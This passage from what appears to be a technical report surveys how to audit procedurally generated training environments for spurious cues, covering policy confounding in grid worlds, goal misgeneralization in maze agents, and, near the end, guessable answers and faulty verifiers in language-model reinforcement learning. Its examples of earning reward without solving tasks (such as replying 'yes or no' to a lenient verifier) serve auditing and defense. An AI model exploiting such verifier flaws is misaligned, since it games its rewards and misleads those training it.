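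An auditor needs to check visible features as well as hidden ones. Shifts in visible features are harmless by Jiang and colleagues' criterion because they do not change the best policy, but training can end in a policy that is only nearly the best. For example, an agent can learn to ignore CoinRun's visible coin when levels with a misplaced coin are rare. A curriculum can make those levels even rarer. It can also replay them more often, which is why researchers have studied regret-based curricula as a remedy for goal misgeneralization.

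### Logging the levels that the agent plays

The driving experiment also shows why an auditor should measure a curriculum's effects instead of predicting them. Jiang and colleagues had introduced the problem with the example of a curriculum that selects icy roads because they are difficult, and so produces an overly cautious driver. But when they logged the tiles that the agents drove over, they found that the ordinary curriculum exposed agents to less ice than random sampling did. They suggest that ice-free tracks allow higher returns and therefore higher regret.

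Garcin and colleagues used logs to measure a correlation directly. In their mazes, moss is more common near the goal and lava is more common far from it. The agent sees only a few tiles around it, so it should follow the moss. This correlation is intended, but a curriculum could weaken it. For each training maze, the researchers recorded how often each tile type occurred at each distance from the goal. They compared this distribution with that of the 512 original mazes using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions.

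All the methods in this table started with the same 512 mazes, so auditing those mazes before training would have given the same result for each method.

| Training method | Divergence | Original mazes solved | New mazes solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sampling of the original mazes | 0 | 99% | 77% |
| Prioritized replay of the original mazes | 0.29 | 100% | 79% |
| Replay with random edits | 0.29 | 66% | 57% |
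| Replay with mazes from a model trained on the originals | 0.11 | 100% | 95% |

Prioritized replay changed the distribution considerably without adding any mazes, but the agents still solved all the original mazes. Random edits produced the same divergence and much worse agents. The size of a shift is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't measure the harm. It also helps to compare the agent's average score on the levels as the curriculum samples them with its average on the original levels. The first average was 0.25 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, for agents trained with random edits, while the difference was close to zero for prioritized replay.

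Most of the shift happened early in training, so an auditor could have detected it long before the end. Curriculum studies often track features such as the number of rooms, but usually one at a time, which can't reveal a correlation between two of them. The maze study is more informative because it records tile type and distance together.

A useful log has one row per episode, with the level's seed or full parameters, when the episode occurred in training, the number of steps and the return. Edited levels need full parameters, because no seed reproduces them. The log should also mark whether the agent learned from the episode, since some versions of prioritized replay use new levels only to estimate their scores. The auditor can then repeat the earlier comparisons on the levels the agent learned from and compare the results with those from a fresh sample from the generator. This extends what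 curriculum researchers already record, but is not an established auditing procedure.

The auditor should analyze the stages of training separately, because combining them can create a correlation that exists in none of them. In the experiments by Furelos-Blanco and colleagues, levels gained rooms and instructions gained steps as training went on. Suppose 20 percent of levels in the first half of training have many rooms and 20 percent have long instructions, and both shares are 80 percent in the second half. If the features are independent within each half, their correlation over all of training is still 0.36.

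A complete log contains everything the agent played, so the auditor can calculate the correlation in the agent's training data exactly, without a significance test. The auditor has to compare separate training runs to find out whether the same curriculum would produce that correlation again.

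## Correlations created by the agent's own behaviour

Filters and curricula change which levels an agent plays, so the correlations they create can be found in a log of those levels. An agent can also create correlations through the way it moves, and even a complete log of levels does not show these. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) calls this policy confounding. An agent with fixed habits sees only a small part of its environment, and within that part one feature can be a proxy for another.

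### How a location replaces a signal

The main example is Frozen T-Maze, a small grid with the start on the left and two goals, one green and one purple, on the right. The agent can always see its own location, but it sees a green or purple signal only in the starting cell, so it has to remember the color. It earns 1 point for reaching the goal of that color, loses 1 point for reaching the other, and loses 0.1 points per step.

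Early in training the agent moves mostly at random, and its location is unrelated to the signal. It then learns to remember the signal and go to the matching goal. Because it loses points for every step, it also learns to take short routes, and it may end up taking an upper path after a green signal and a lower path after a purple one. From then on, an agent on the upper path must have seen green. It can use the signal to choose its first move, forget the signal, and follow the path to the correct goal.

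This habit does not reduce the agent's reward in training. To expose it, Suau and colleagues put ice in the middle of the maze, which made the agent slip from one path to the other. Agents trained with PPO, the standard algorithm from the Sonic experiments, could then no longer choose the correct goal. The ice only pushed them into situations that were possible in the original maze but they had stopped visiting.

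An audit of the generator's parameters would find nothing wrong, because the only thing that varies between episodes is the color, which is supposed to determine the right goal. An audit of random rollouts would find nothing either. Suppose both colors are equally likely and the agent takes the path that matches the signal with probability q. The mutual information between path and signal, in bits, is

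I = 1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂(1 − q).

This is 0 for an agent that picks a path at random (q = 0.5), 0.53 when q is 0.9, and 1 when the agent always takes the matching path. As q rises, the agent gains less reward from remembering the signal. When q is 0.99, an agent that forgets the signal after its first move reaches the wrong goal in 1 percent of episodes, which lowers its average reward by 0.02 points.

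### Observing a feature and setting it

The formal definition of policy confounding compares what an auditor observes with what happens after an intervention. In rollouts of the habitual agent, an agent at the green goal always earns 1 point. If the auditor instead places the agent at the green goal regardless of the signal, it earns 1 point in half of the episodes and loses 1 in the other half. Researchers in causal inference write such an intervention with the do-operator, where do(X = x) means that someone has set X to the value x from outside:

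average reward given "at the green goal" = 1

average reward given do("at the green goal") = 0

Suau and colleagues call the variables that an agent keeps track of its state representation, Φ. A policy π confounds this representation if, for some state s and action a,

R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a),

where R^π is the reward predicted from those variables. The representation also counts as confounded if the intervention changes the prediction of what the agent will observe next.

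Their Theorem 1 gives a condition under which this happens. It starts with a smallest set of variables that predicts rewards and next states everywhere, including in states the agent never visits. In Frozen T-Maze, this set consists of the signal and the current location. If some policy makes a strictly smaller set sufficient for the states it does visit, that policy confounds the smaller set. The proof is by contradiction. If interventions made no difference, the smaller set would work everywhere, and the original set would not have been a smallest one. The theorem shows that an agent with this policy can ignore a variable it needs elsewhere and still predict correctly in the states it visits, but not that the agent will learn to ignore it.

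A policy can also make an irrelevant variable useful, which is how Suau and colleagues interpret the Sonic timer.

An auditor with a simulator can make such interventions directly. An earlier experiment, in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya et al., 2021), used a maze in which a grass or sand tile at the start shows whether the reward is at the left or right end. The agent sees only the tiles next to it, so it soon loses sight of the cue. The researchers compared an agent that had internal memory to one that didn't. Both almost always found the reward, and both walked along the side of the corridor that matched the cue.

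The researchers then pushed each agent to the opposite wall partway down the corridor. The agent with memory still reached the reward with a probability of 0.996. For the agent without memory, the probability fell from 0.990 to 0.107 after a grass cue and from 0.977 to 0.004 after a sand cue. It had been using the nearest wall to keep track of the cue, so after the push it followed the wrong wall. The levels were the same for both agents, and ordinary rollouts could not have revealed the difference between the agents.

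In another of their mazes, the generator itself created the correlation by always making the floor sand when the reward was on the left and grass when it was on the right. An agent trained on these levels followed the floor, and its success rate fell to about 50 percent when the researchers moved the reward. An auditor could have found this correlation before training any agent by comparing floor type with reward position in the generated levels, whereas the correlation between wall and cue did not exist until an agent began to walk.

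### Experiments in three grid worlds

Suau and colleagues trained agents in Frozen T-Maze and two other small environments, with 10 random seeds for each setting. At regular intervals, they tested the agents in a version of the environment that forced them off their usual path.

| Environment | What a habitual agent can ignore | Change in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen T-Maze | the signal | ice moves the agent to the other path |
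| Key2Door | whether it has already collected the key | the agent starts near the door, without the key |
| Diversion | which of two rows it is in | an obstacle forces it from the top row to the bottom row |

In Key2Door, the agent collects a key at one end of a corridor and opens a door at the other. It always starts near the key, so it has the key by the time it approaches the door. The problem does not depend on memory. In Diversion, the agent can see its row and column at every step, but the best route never leaves the top row, so the agent can learn to ignore the row.

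In all three environments, PPO's return in the test version rose at first, then fell once the agent had settled on one route, while its return in the training version stayed high. PPO learns only from episodes its current policy has just produced. The researchers also tried DQN, which learns from random samples of past steps stored in a replay buffer. With a buffer of 100,000 steps, DQN performed optimally in both versions long after it had found the best route, because the buffer still contained the varied behavior of earlier policies. With a buffer of 10,000 steps, recent episodes replaced the old ones, and DQN's test return also fell.

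More varied behaviour helped in some cases. In Frozen T-Maze, DQN with the small buffer did well if it kept choosing 10% of its actions at random, and PPO did well if the environment replaced 20% of its actions with random ones. Random actions also helped in Diversion but were not enough in Key2Door.

Figures in a follow-up paper, Suau's *Breaking Habits* (2025), probably explain the exception. Suau calculated how often an agent in the cell next to the door has the key, in a version of Key2Door where the only actions are left and right.

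| Share of moves that are optimal | Probability of having the key next to the door |
|---|---|
| 50% (random) | 0.832 |
| 60% | 0.931 |
| 70% | 0.982 |
| 80% | 0.997 |
| 90% | 0.999 |

If random actions replace 20 percent of an optimal agent's moves, half of the replacements are still correct, so 90 percent of its moves remain optimal. According to the table, such an agent would be next to the door without the key only about once in a thousand visits. The table also shows that random rollouts can contain the correlation, because an agent that wanders at random starts close to the key and usually picks it up before reaching the far end.

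The main finding of the follow-up concerns the training algorithm. Methods like PPO make an action more likely according to how well it turned out. They can measure this by the action's expected return, Q, or by its advantage, which is Q minus the average return the agent expects from its current situation. Suau proves that the advantage equals

A = (1 − p) × (Q − Q_other),

where p is how often this combination of state and action occurs among all those that look the same to the agent's representation, and Q_other is the average return of the rest. Common combinations therefore have little influence on the policy, and rare ones have more. Consider an agent that makes 90 percent of its moves optimally and keeps track only of its location. Next to the door, moving right has a Q of 1 with the key and 0 without it. The advantages are 0.006 and −0.994, so the rare visit without the key has by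 far the larger effect.

PPO agents trained on advantages did well in the training and test versions of all three environments, while agents trained on Q did poorly in the test versions. PPO usually works with advantages, which makes its failures in the 2023 experiments puzzling. Suau suggests the cause is a common implementation step that rescales the advantages within each batch. When the new experiments included that step, the benefit of training on advantages disappeared. Larger batches partly compensated for training on Q in Key2Door and Diversion, but helped little in Frozen T-Maze.

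The generator was the same in all these comparisons, so no audit of its levels could have predicted which agents would fail. Both papers used tiny environments designed to expose the problem, and Suau draws no conclusion about more complex ones.

There is some less specific evidence from larger environments. Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023), in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, trained 160 agents to control simulated robots, then let each agent take over partway through another agent's successful run. PPO agents controlling a humanoid robot fell in 3.9 percent of ordinary tests, but in 81.6 percent of handovers from other PPO agents. Each agent had learned to balance in its own posture. For a four-legged robot, which is much harder to topple, the failure rate rose only from 1.0 to 3.5 percent.

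Suau and colleagues regard the humanoid result as a simple form of policy confounding. It could also mean that the agents lacked practice in unfamiliar postures and had not relied on any particular false cue. In the grid worlds, by contrast, the researchers knew which variable the agents had dropped.

### Whose rollouts to audit

The policy an auditor chooses to play the levels determines which correlations appear in the data. The table compares four options, using path and signal in Frozen T-Maze as an example.

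| Source of rollouts | Path and signal | Correlations it can reveal | Correlations it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0 bits | those due to the levels and their layout | those due to skilled behavior, or far from the start |
| Scripted expert | 0 to 1 bit | those along the scripted route | those along other good routes |
| Agent in mid-training | 0.53 bits if q is 0.9 | those in the current training data | those that develop later |
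| Converged agent | 1 bit | those due to its final habits | those due to other agents' habits |

Random rollouts take little compute and need no training, but they rarely succeed in difficult levels. *Offline Reinforcement Learning Hands-On* (2020) describes a dataset that a random agent collected in a grid with lava, in which only 3.1 percent of episodes earned any reward. A random CoinRun agent would rarely reach the coin, so an auditor could learn little about what happens near it.

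Random rollouts can also make a correlation look weaker than it will be for the trained agent. *Explore-Go* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2024) uses a cross-shaped grid with the goal in the center and four training levels. Each level has its own background color and starts the agent at the end of a different arm. An optimal agent walks straight to the center, so color predicts its best action perfectly. An agent that explores can move from arm to arm and see every color in every position, and the correlation is zero across all the states it can reach. PPO agents that trained mostly on the direct routes failed when the background had a new color. Agents that began each episode with a random number of exploratory moves did much better.

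The example also shows why an auditor needs a table of levels as well as rollouts. Color is linked to starting position in the four levels, and this link is visible before any agent moves. The agent's behavior then creates a correlation between color and the best action.

A scripted expert, a program that follows hand-written rules, reaches the reward reliably. But a deterministic script always takes the same action in the same state, and the choice of script can decide the result of the audit. Suau and colleagues note that Frozen T-Maze has several optimal routes and that an agent can forget the signal only if its two routes don't overlap. A script whose two routes are the same until the last turn gives 0 bits along the shared part, while an equally good script whose routes separate at the first step gives 1 bit. An auditor should therefore use several scripts, or one that chooses at random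 among equally good moves.

Habits are easiest to see in a converged agent, but they may be specific to that agent. Lan and colleagues plotted the states that six humanoid agents visited and found almost no overlap, even between agents trained with the same algorithm. To learn what a generator tends to produce, an auditor therefore needs rollouts from several training runs.

The complete log of a training run is a useful compromise between expert data and random data. *A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compared 150 datasets from six environments, measuring the average return and the number of distinct state-action combinations in each. Expert data had the highest returns but low coverage, while random data had better coverage but low returns. Logs of everything an agent did during training had a good balance of both. The study examined which data agents learn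 from best, but coverage also matters for an audit, because an auditor can separate two features only if the data contain states in which they differ. As with curricula, the auditor should analyze the log in stages.

Comparing the converged agent's rollouts with random ones helps to locate the cause of a correlation. If the correlation appears only in the converged agent's rollouts, the agent's behavior probably created it. If it appears in both, the cause may be the generator, or a layout like Key2Door's in which almost any behavior produces it. This comparison follows from the experiments above, but no published protocol prescribes it.

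### Repeating the audit during training

If the correlations change as the agent learns, an auditor could repeat the audit every few thousand steps. This would catch correlations that an audit before training misses. The agent can't learn to rely on a correlation before it exists, and Suau and colleagues add that agents have little reason to rely on one while their policy is still changing. There should therefore be some time between when a correlation first appears and when the agent comes to rely on it.

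Their measurements in Frozen T-Maze give an idea of how long. They changed only the color of the signal in the agent's recent observations and measured how much its action probabilities changed. After 10,000 steps of training, the signal strongly affected the agent's choice in the cell where it turns toward the goal. After 30,000 steps the effect was weaker, and after 100,000 it was gone. An audit every 10,000 steps might have caught the change in time. But PPO updated its network every 128 steps, so the agent would have gone through 78 rounds of updates between audits, each using data in which path and signal were already correlated. By the time a correlation is strong enough to notice, the agent has been training on it for a while and may have learned it.

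A bigger problem is that the correlation alone doesn't show whether the agent has learned the habit. In Key2Door, location and key are strongly correlated from the first random moves, yet the agents trained on advantages continued to pay attention to the key. Any efficient route links locations, times and past events, so a competent agent also produces many harmless correlations, too many for an auditor to stop training at each one.

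The agent's progress also affects which correlations language models learn. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, trained models to answer factual questions with web search and math problems with a Python interpreter, and added an irrelevant tag to all the questions of one kind. When a tag from the factual questions was later added to math problems, the models searched needlessly up to 39.2 percentage points more often than without it. Tags from the math problems had little comparable effect on the use of Python, although the training data were equally unbalanced and an audit of them would have given both tags the same score. The models had improved at the factual questions during training but hardly at the math. A swapped-tag experiment showed that the tag's wording mattered too.

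Testing the agent itself is more informative than computing more correlations. If the auditor tests each checkpoint in a modified environment, as Suau and colleagues did, a falling return reveals the habit directly, and the designer can go back to a checkpoint from before the fall. Changing the signal in the agent's observations can reveal the habit even earlier. Both tests require the auditor to guess beforehand which feature the agent might stop using.

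In the handover test by Lan and colleagues, other agents supply the unusual states, so the test requires no guess. It can show that something is wrong, but it can't identify the feature. The same idea can also serve as a remedy. When the researchers started some training episodes from states the agent had visited earlier in training, the failure rates of one algorithm, SAC, fell by more than two thirds in most settings, with no loss in ordinary performance.

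Other ways of adding variety have drawbacks. Too much random noise can change which policy is best, for example by making a route along a cliff too dangerous. In *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024) added random moves to the replay buffer of a DQN agent in a four-room maze. The agent did slightly better in new mazes, but its estimates of future return became less accurate because it rarely learned what would have followed those moves.

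## Feature combinations, inseparable features and intermediate steps

Most of the checks so far compare one feature at a time with the reward or the intended cue. They can miss a confound that consists of a combination of two features, and they can't separate two features that always occur together. They also can't tell a goal from a step that leads to it in every training level. An auditor can only check features that someone has thought to list.

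### Features that matter only in combination

Suppose a generator flips two fair coins for each maze, one to decide whether the hall has a torch and the other to decide whether the floor is mossy. Because of a bug, the reward is behind the left door whenever the maze has a torch or a mossy floor but not both.

| Torch | Moss | Reward | Share of mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | right | 25% |
| yes | no | left | 25% |
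| no | yes | left | 25% |
| yes | yes | right | 25% |

Half of the mazes with a torch have the reward on the left, and so do half of those without one. The torch therefore has zero mutual information with the reward's side, and so does the moss. But an agent that checks for both can always choose the correct door, so the pair carries one bit of information about the reward's side. This relationship is called exclusive-or (XOR).

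Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, split the information that two features X₁ and X₂ carry about an outcome Y into four parts:

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundancy + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergy

Redundancy is information that either feature provides by itself, and synergy is information that only the combination provides. For the torch and the moss, synergy is 1 bit and the other parts are 0. If both features were copies of the same coin flip and that flip decided the reward's side, redundancy would be 1 bit and the rest 0. An auditor who subtracts I(X₁; Y) and I(X₂; Y) from the total gets synergy minus redundancy, so a result of 0 can mean that both are 0 or that they cancel out. Reporting all three values is safer than reporting only the difference.

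The zeros in the example depend on the generator including each feature with probability one half. If it puts a torch in 60 percent of mazes instead, the reward is on the left in 60 percent of mazes without moss and 40 percent of mazes with it. Moss alone then carries 0.029 bits of information about the reward's position, which an auditor could easily detect in 800 levels. Generators draw many features with unequal probabilities, so a combination will often produce a weak signal in the single-feature tests. An auditor could mistake a signal this small for a minor problem, even though the two features together determine the reward's position.

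### The cost of searching combinations

An auditor with 50 features can quickly test all 1,225 pairs and all 19,600 triples, but there are about 2.1 million sets of five and 10 billion sets of ten. Larger combinations also need more data. Three unrelated features with ten values each form 1,000 combinations, and the plug-in estimate from 10,000 levels will be about 0.07 bits too high.

Keeping the most informative single feature and then looking for its best partner doesn't help with exclusive-or, because every single feature scores zero. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, study the general version of this problem, called a sparse parity. The label depends on whether an even or odd number of k particular bits are on, out of n random bits. The parity of any other set of bits has zero correlation with the label, even if that set includes all but one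 of the correct bits.

On the order of k log n examples contain enough information to identify the set. But methods that rely on noisy estimates of averages, such as correlation tests, need on the order of nᵏ queries, about as many as trying every set. If the rule has no exceptions, Gaussian elimination can find the set quickly. An auditor could use it on yes-or-no features, much like the earlier calculation that finds weighted sums that never vary. It fails when even a small share of labels is wrong, and it finds only parities.

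Neural networks can learn such rules anyway. Barak and colleagues trained 15 network designs on strings of 10, 20 or 30 bits, with two, three or four relevant bits. With a suitable learning rate, every design solved every version within 100,000 training steps in at least a fifth of the attempts. Most error curves stayed flat for a long time and then fell suddenly, although the networks had been making gradual progress internally. Training time grew steeply with the number of relevant bits, so an agent will probably learn a simple cue first if one is available. These networks learned from labeled examples, which may make such rules easier to learn than rewards do.

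Combinations also matter in data that nobody designed as a puzzle. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* reports a test on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. A classifier that saw only the second sentence had an accuracy of 70.1 percent. Adding the last noun of the first sentence raised accuracy to 74.6 percent, solving 15 percent of the examples that the first classifier got wrong. For instance, the word "camera" together with a sentence about a crying boy pointed to a contradiction, because several training examples paired children smiling at a camera with sentences about crying.

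### Why balancing everything removes the task

A designer who finds a suspicious correlation can balance the data by adding or removing examples until the feature no longer predicts the outcome. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that this can't solve the problem in general. They give a training set of four phrases with positive or negative labels:

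| Phrase | Label |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Every word occurs once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. A model can still get a perfect score by memorizing the word pairs, and may then classify "not very good" as positive because it contains "very good".

Balancing pairs of words as well as single words can remove the signal the model is supposed to learn. If the task is exclusive-or, balancing every pair gives each combination both labels equally often, which leaves nothing to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky extend this to whole documents. If the longest document has n words, balancing every combination of up to n words leaves no signal. They leave open whether an intermediate level of balancing removes all the false cues and keeps the real ones.

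The same thing can happen in the earlier maze with a red and a blue door, if the generator arranges the doors at random and the sign shows the color of the rewarded one. Neither the color on the sign nor the arrangement of the doors reveals the reward's side by itself, but together they determine it, as the torch and the moss do. An auditor who searched all pairs would find that both of these pairs score 1 bit, and would need the designer's statement of the goal to tell which pair is the task and which is the bug. Balancing all pairs would make the sign useless for finding the reward.

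Unlike the creators of language datasets, a level designer can have the generator flip a separate coin for the rewarded side and use the result only to place the reward and choose the sign's color. Every other feature, and every combination of those features, is then independent of the reward's side, so the designer doesn't have to search for combinations or balance them. This holds only if no later step, such as a filter for unsolvable mazes, depends on where the reward is. It also doesn't prevent false cues in the sign itself. If the red sign is always larger than the blue one, an agent can use size instead of color.

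### The yellow line and the yellow gem

Two properties of the same object can be impossible to separate. In their second maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues rewarded agents for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a random place, so the agents couldn't rely on its location. But the target was always both yellow and a line. For the test, the researchers replaced it with a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went to the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials, not counting those where the red line blocked the way.

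In Williams and Beer's terms, color and shape are fully redundant here. As with the coin and the end of the level in CoinRun, reward data can't show which one the designer meant. The agent's choice of the gem is a failure only if the designer meant it to seek lines.

Agents don't always prefer color either. Those that Brown and Young trained on objects such as a red cross tended to follow shape. Brown and Young frame the problem as predicting an agent's behavior in new environments from its training, and they compare more than 100 training procedures, each in over 250 unfamiliar environments.

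### More than 1,000 agents

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, investigated why the agents chose the gem. They first noticed that the agent often couldn't see the red line in the original test. The game shrinks each image from 512 × 512 to 64 × 64 pixels before the agent sees it. In a sample of 100 levels, this made the line invisible about half of the time and the gem invisible only about 20 percent of the time. The 89 percent is therefore weaker evidence of a preference than it seems.

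The researchers built a simpler version of the environment with 5 × 5 mazes, pure colors and no dead ends, in which both objects stayed visible at the lower resolution. Training an agent took about 40 minutes of computing instead of 40 hours, so they could train more than 1,000 agents. They measured ability by the number of steps an agent needed to reach an object, which was about 4 for a trained agent and 96 for a random one. An agent on its way to one object crossed an invisible second object about 20 percent of the time, so reaching an object first in 80 percent of tests counted as a full preference.

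The first 100 agents differed only in their random seed, which set the network's initial weights and the training levels. After training on a yellow line, most strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line. When the researchers made the line green instead of red, many agents chose the line, while others still chose the gem.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute this to how computers store color. An image is three grids of numbers, or channels, for red, green and blue, and pure yellow is high in both red and green. An agent can find a yellow line using only one channel. If it uses the green channel, it can't see a red line on a black background, so it goes to the yellow gem. The agent may only be looking for a bright spot in one channel, even though it seems to prefer color over shape.

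To test the explanation, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents with black backgrounds instead of textured ones. When these agents had to choose between a red and a green line, they split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. Agents that chose the green line over the red one also tended to choose the yellow gem over the red line. The first preference accounted for 56 percent of the variation in the second, so the channel explains much but not all of the behavior. In another experiment, the target was a red line on black, which is visible in only one channel. The researchers expected no misgeneralization, but when the agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, they split about evenly. The researchers could not explain this result.

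They also trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three channels, and gave each agent 11 different choices between two objects. Some agents behaved in ways that were rare or unique:

| Agent | Behavior |
|---|---|
| 439 | the only capable agent with a strong preference for a white gem over a yellow line |
| 2875 | worse than random when both lines were pure red, green or blue |
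| 56 and 3824 | no preference for the white line over a yellow one, as if they ignored the blue channel |
| 2505 | no color preference, and capable in every test |

In a different group, an agent trained on red lines went to a blue line when choosing between blue and green. The researchers found these cases by searching a large table of results for anything unusual, so "one in 512" is only a rough estimate of how often a particular oddity occurs.

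As with the habitual agents in the previous section, no audit of the levels could have predicted which agent would become an outlier. Testing a few agents may not reveal one either. If one training run in 512 produces a behavior, 100 runs have only an 18 percent chance of including it. An audit can still show that the target's color and shape never vary independently. If the designer wants agents to go to lines, the generator can produce lines of many colors and add yellow gems that earn no reward. But other properties may remain tied to the goal. The original target was always diagonal as well as yellow, so the designer would also have to decide whether a horizontal line should count.

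### Keys that really do lead to reward

A confound can be something the agent needs in order to earn reward. Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this with Keys and Chests, a maze game that Matthew Barnett had suggested in 2019. The agent picks up a key by walking over it. If it reaches a chest while it has a key, the chest opens and the key is used up. Only opening a chest earns a reward. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and the test levels had twice as many keys as chests.

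In the test, the agent collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. The detour lowered its discounted return. Sometimes it tried to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen, and spent the rest of the episode there. The researchers describe its goal as collecting as many keys as possible and visiting some chests along the way. They suggest that this goal was easier to learn because the agent came across keys more often than rewards.

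A key enables the agent to open a chest, so the correlation between keys and reward in training is not spurious. With K keys and C chests, the most chests an agent can open is the smaller of K and C. The table illustrates this with two invented levels.

| | Training level: 3 keys, 6 chests | Test level: 6 keys, 3 chests |
|---|---|---|
| Most chests the agent can open | 3 | 3 |
| Gain from one more key | 1 chest | 0 |
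| Gain from one more chest | 0 | 1 chest |

An auditor can't expose this confound with the causal test from the previous section, which can detect a false cue by setting a feature from outside and checking whether the reward changes. Adding a key to a training level lets a competent agent earn more reward, while adding a chest does not. This result would be evidence that keys matter more than chests, which is true in the training levels but false in the test levels.

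Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, draw a similar distinction for language data. They define a feature's probability of necessity as the chance that changing the feature would change an example's label. Its probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example without it would produce the label. Both are low for a director's name in a film review. The word "not" is often necessary for the right label but rarely sufficient. A key is always necessary to open a chest. In the training levels, where there is always a closed chest left, one more key is also sufficient for a competent agent to open one more chest, but in the test levels one more key is often not sufficient.

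The difference affects which repairs work. Joshi and colleagues trained a language model on sentence pairs with balanced labels, where either all the pairs ended in two exclamation marks or none did. The model did about equally well on both kinds of pair, so it had learned to ignore the punctuation. They repeated the experiment with word overlap, which helps to determine whether one sentence follows from another. A model trained only on pairs with high overlap did poorly on pairs with low overlap, so it needed examples with low overlap even though the labels were balanced.

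In Keys and Chests, the designer can't make keys independent of reward without changing the game. The agent has to collect keys but learn when to stop, so it needs levels in which some keys are useless. The mix of levels affects what agents learn, as a later section discusses.

A coverage check could reveal the gap before training. With twice as many chests as keys, the agent can never hold more keys than there are closed chests, so the feature "the agent has a spare key" is false in every state of every training level. More generally, an auditor can check, for each step that leads to the reward, whether any training level contains a situation in which that step no longer helps the agent get reward. This check follows from the example but is not an established procedure.

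### Features that nobody listed

An audit covers only the features its author can name, but a network can respond to any function of the numbers in an image, including many that have no name. A 64 × 64 color image contains 12,288 numbers, which form about 75 million pairs and 309 billion triples. Before the experiments on the yellow line, an auditor might have listed "yellow" and "line" but probably not "bright in the green channel". The keys in the inventory display would also have been easy to overlook.

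*Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* argues that nobody can list every way for a model to cheat, and that anyone who could write down all the necessary tests would already have a set of rules that solves the task. The second argument is less convincing for games, where the program stores the coin's position and a scripted player may solve the levels perfectly. Even with a correct solution, though, the auditor still lacks a list of all the wrong ones.

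The auditor can run a partial-input test on the raw images without first listing the features to check. In the maze with the two doors, the auditor would hide the sign and train a network to predict the rewarded side from the rest of the image. This test can find combinations such as the torch and the moss, and it is probably the best available check for features that nobody has thought of.

However, as with Sonic's scoreboard, a successful test doesn't identify the cue. The auditor can hide more parts of the image and retrain, but this shows which region matters, not which property of it. Saliency maps are not much clearer. When Langosco and colleagues made such maps for the CoinRun agents' critic, the maps highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin. They could not tell from the maps whether the coin mattered too. Some saws also seemed to have a positive influence on the estimated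 return.

The auditor's network failing to beat chance is also only weak evidence that the levels are clean. In Barak and colleagues' experiments, networks often performed at chance for most of training and then suddenly learned the rule, so an auditor who stopped too early would have found nothing. Network size also matters. SWAG's creators removed false cues from their language dataset by filtering out answers that were easy for their classifiers. According to Schwartz and Stanovsky, the first systems tested on it scored 59 percent, but a later, larger language model scored 86 percent. The auditor's network should therefore be at least as capable as the agent and train for at least as long.

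In the case of the yellow line, an auditor could not use even a perfect predictor to discover that agents could learn to go to yellow gems. To look for unintended cues, the auditor has to hide the intended one, and hiding the line removes both its color and its shape. If nothing else in the maze indicated the target's position, the predictor would do no better than chance.

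## Confounds, guessable answers and faulty rewards in language-model environments

Generators also produce training tasks for language models, including logic puzzles, coding tasks and questions that require tools such as web search. The model reads a task as text and writes a reply. A program called a verifier then checks the reply and sets the reward. Researchers call this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. One task corresponds to a level, and one attempt to an episode.

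*Reasoning Gym* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) presents a library of more than 100 puzzle generators with matching verifiers, in areas such as algebra, logic and graph theory. Each generator has parameters that control the difficulty, structure and style of its puzzles. The designers wanted tasks with many possible answers, partly to make it harder to earn reward without solving them. Most tasks, such as sorting a list of numbers, fit this aim, but some have very few possible answers. In one, the model predicts whether a detector will light up and answers "on", "off" or "undetermined". In another, the model sometimes has to say whether a year is a leap year. If the generator draws years evenly, a model that always answers "no" to this question will be right about 76 percent of the time.

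*Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) points out that flawed reasoning often earns reward by luck when there are few possible answers. Suppose a model reasons soundly in 30 percent of its attempts and otherwise guesses evenly among m answers. It earns the reward with probability 0.3 + 0.7/m. With three possible answers, this is 53 percent, and 44 percent of the rewarded replies contain flawed reasoning. With 1,000 possible answers, only 0.2 percent of the rewarded replies do. Wrong options that are easy to rule out have the same effect as having fewer options.

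### Three different faults

An environment has a confound if its reward is correct but a cue predicts the right answer. It has a guessable answer if its reward is correct but a model can get much of that reward by always giving the same reply. It has a faulty reward if its verifier rewards incorrect work. The table gives an example of each fault in a puzzle where the model must say whether a maze has a path to the exit.

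| Fault | How the environment works | Correlation between maze size and a "yes" answer | Score without solving the maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confound | 80% of small mazes and 20% of large ones have a path | −0.6 | 80%, by judging from size |
| Guessable answer | 90% of all mazes have a path | 0 | 90%, by always replying "yes" |
| Faulty reward | half of all mazes have a path, but the verifier accepts any reply that contains the right word | 0 | 100%, by replying "yes or no" |

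A correlation check on the puzzles detects only the confound, and only if the auditor has listed maze size as a feature. It misses the guessable answer because a constant reply doesn't depend on anything in the puzzle. The auditor can find that fault by counting how often each answer is the correct one, since the most common answer's share of the puzzles is the highest score a model can get by always giving the same reply.

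The faulty reward is harder to find because the mazes and their correct answers are fine. Comparing features of the replies with reward would show an auditor that replies containing both words always succeed. That correlation alone doesn't show a fault, because touching the coin in CoinRun also predicts reward perfectly, and touching the coin is the intended goal. The auditor also needs separate evidence of which replies are correct.

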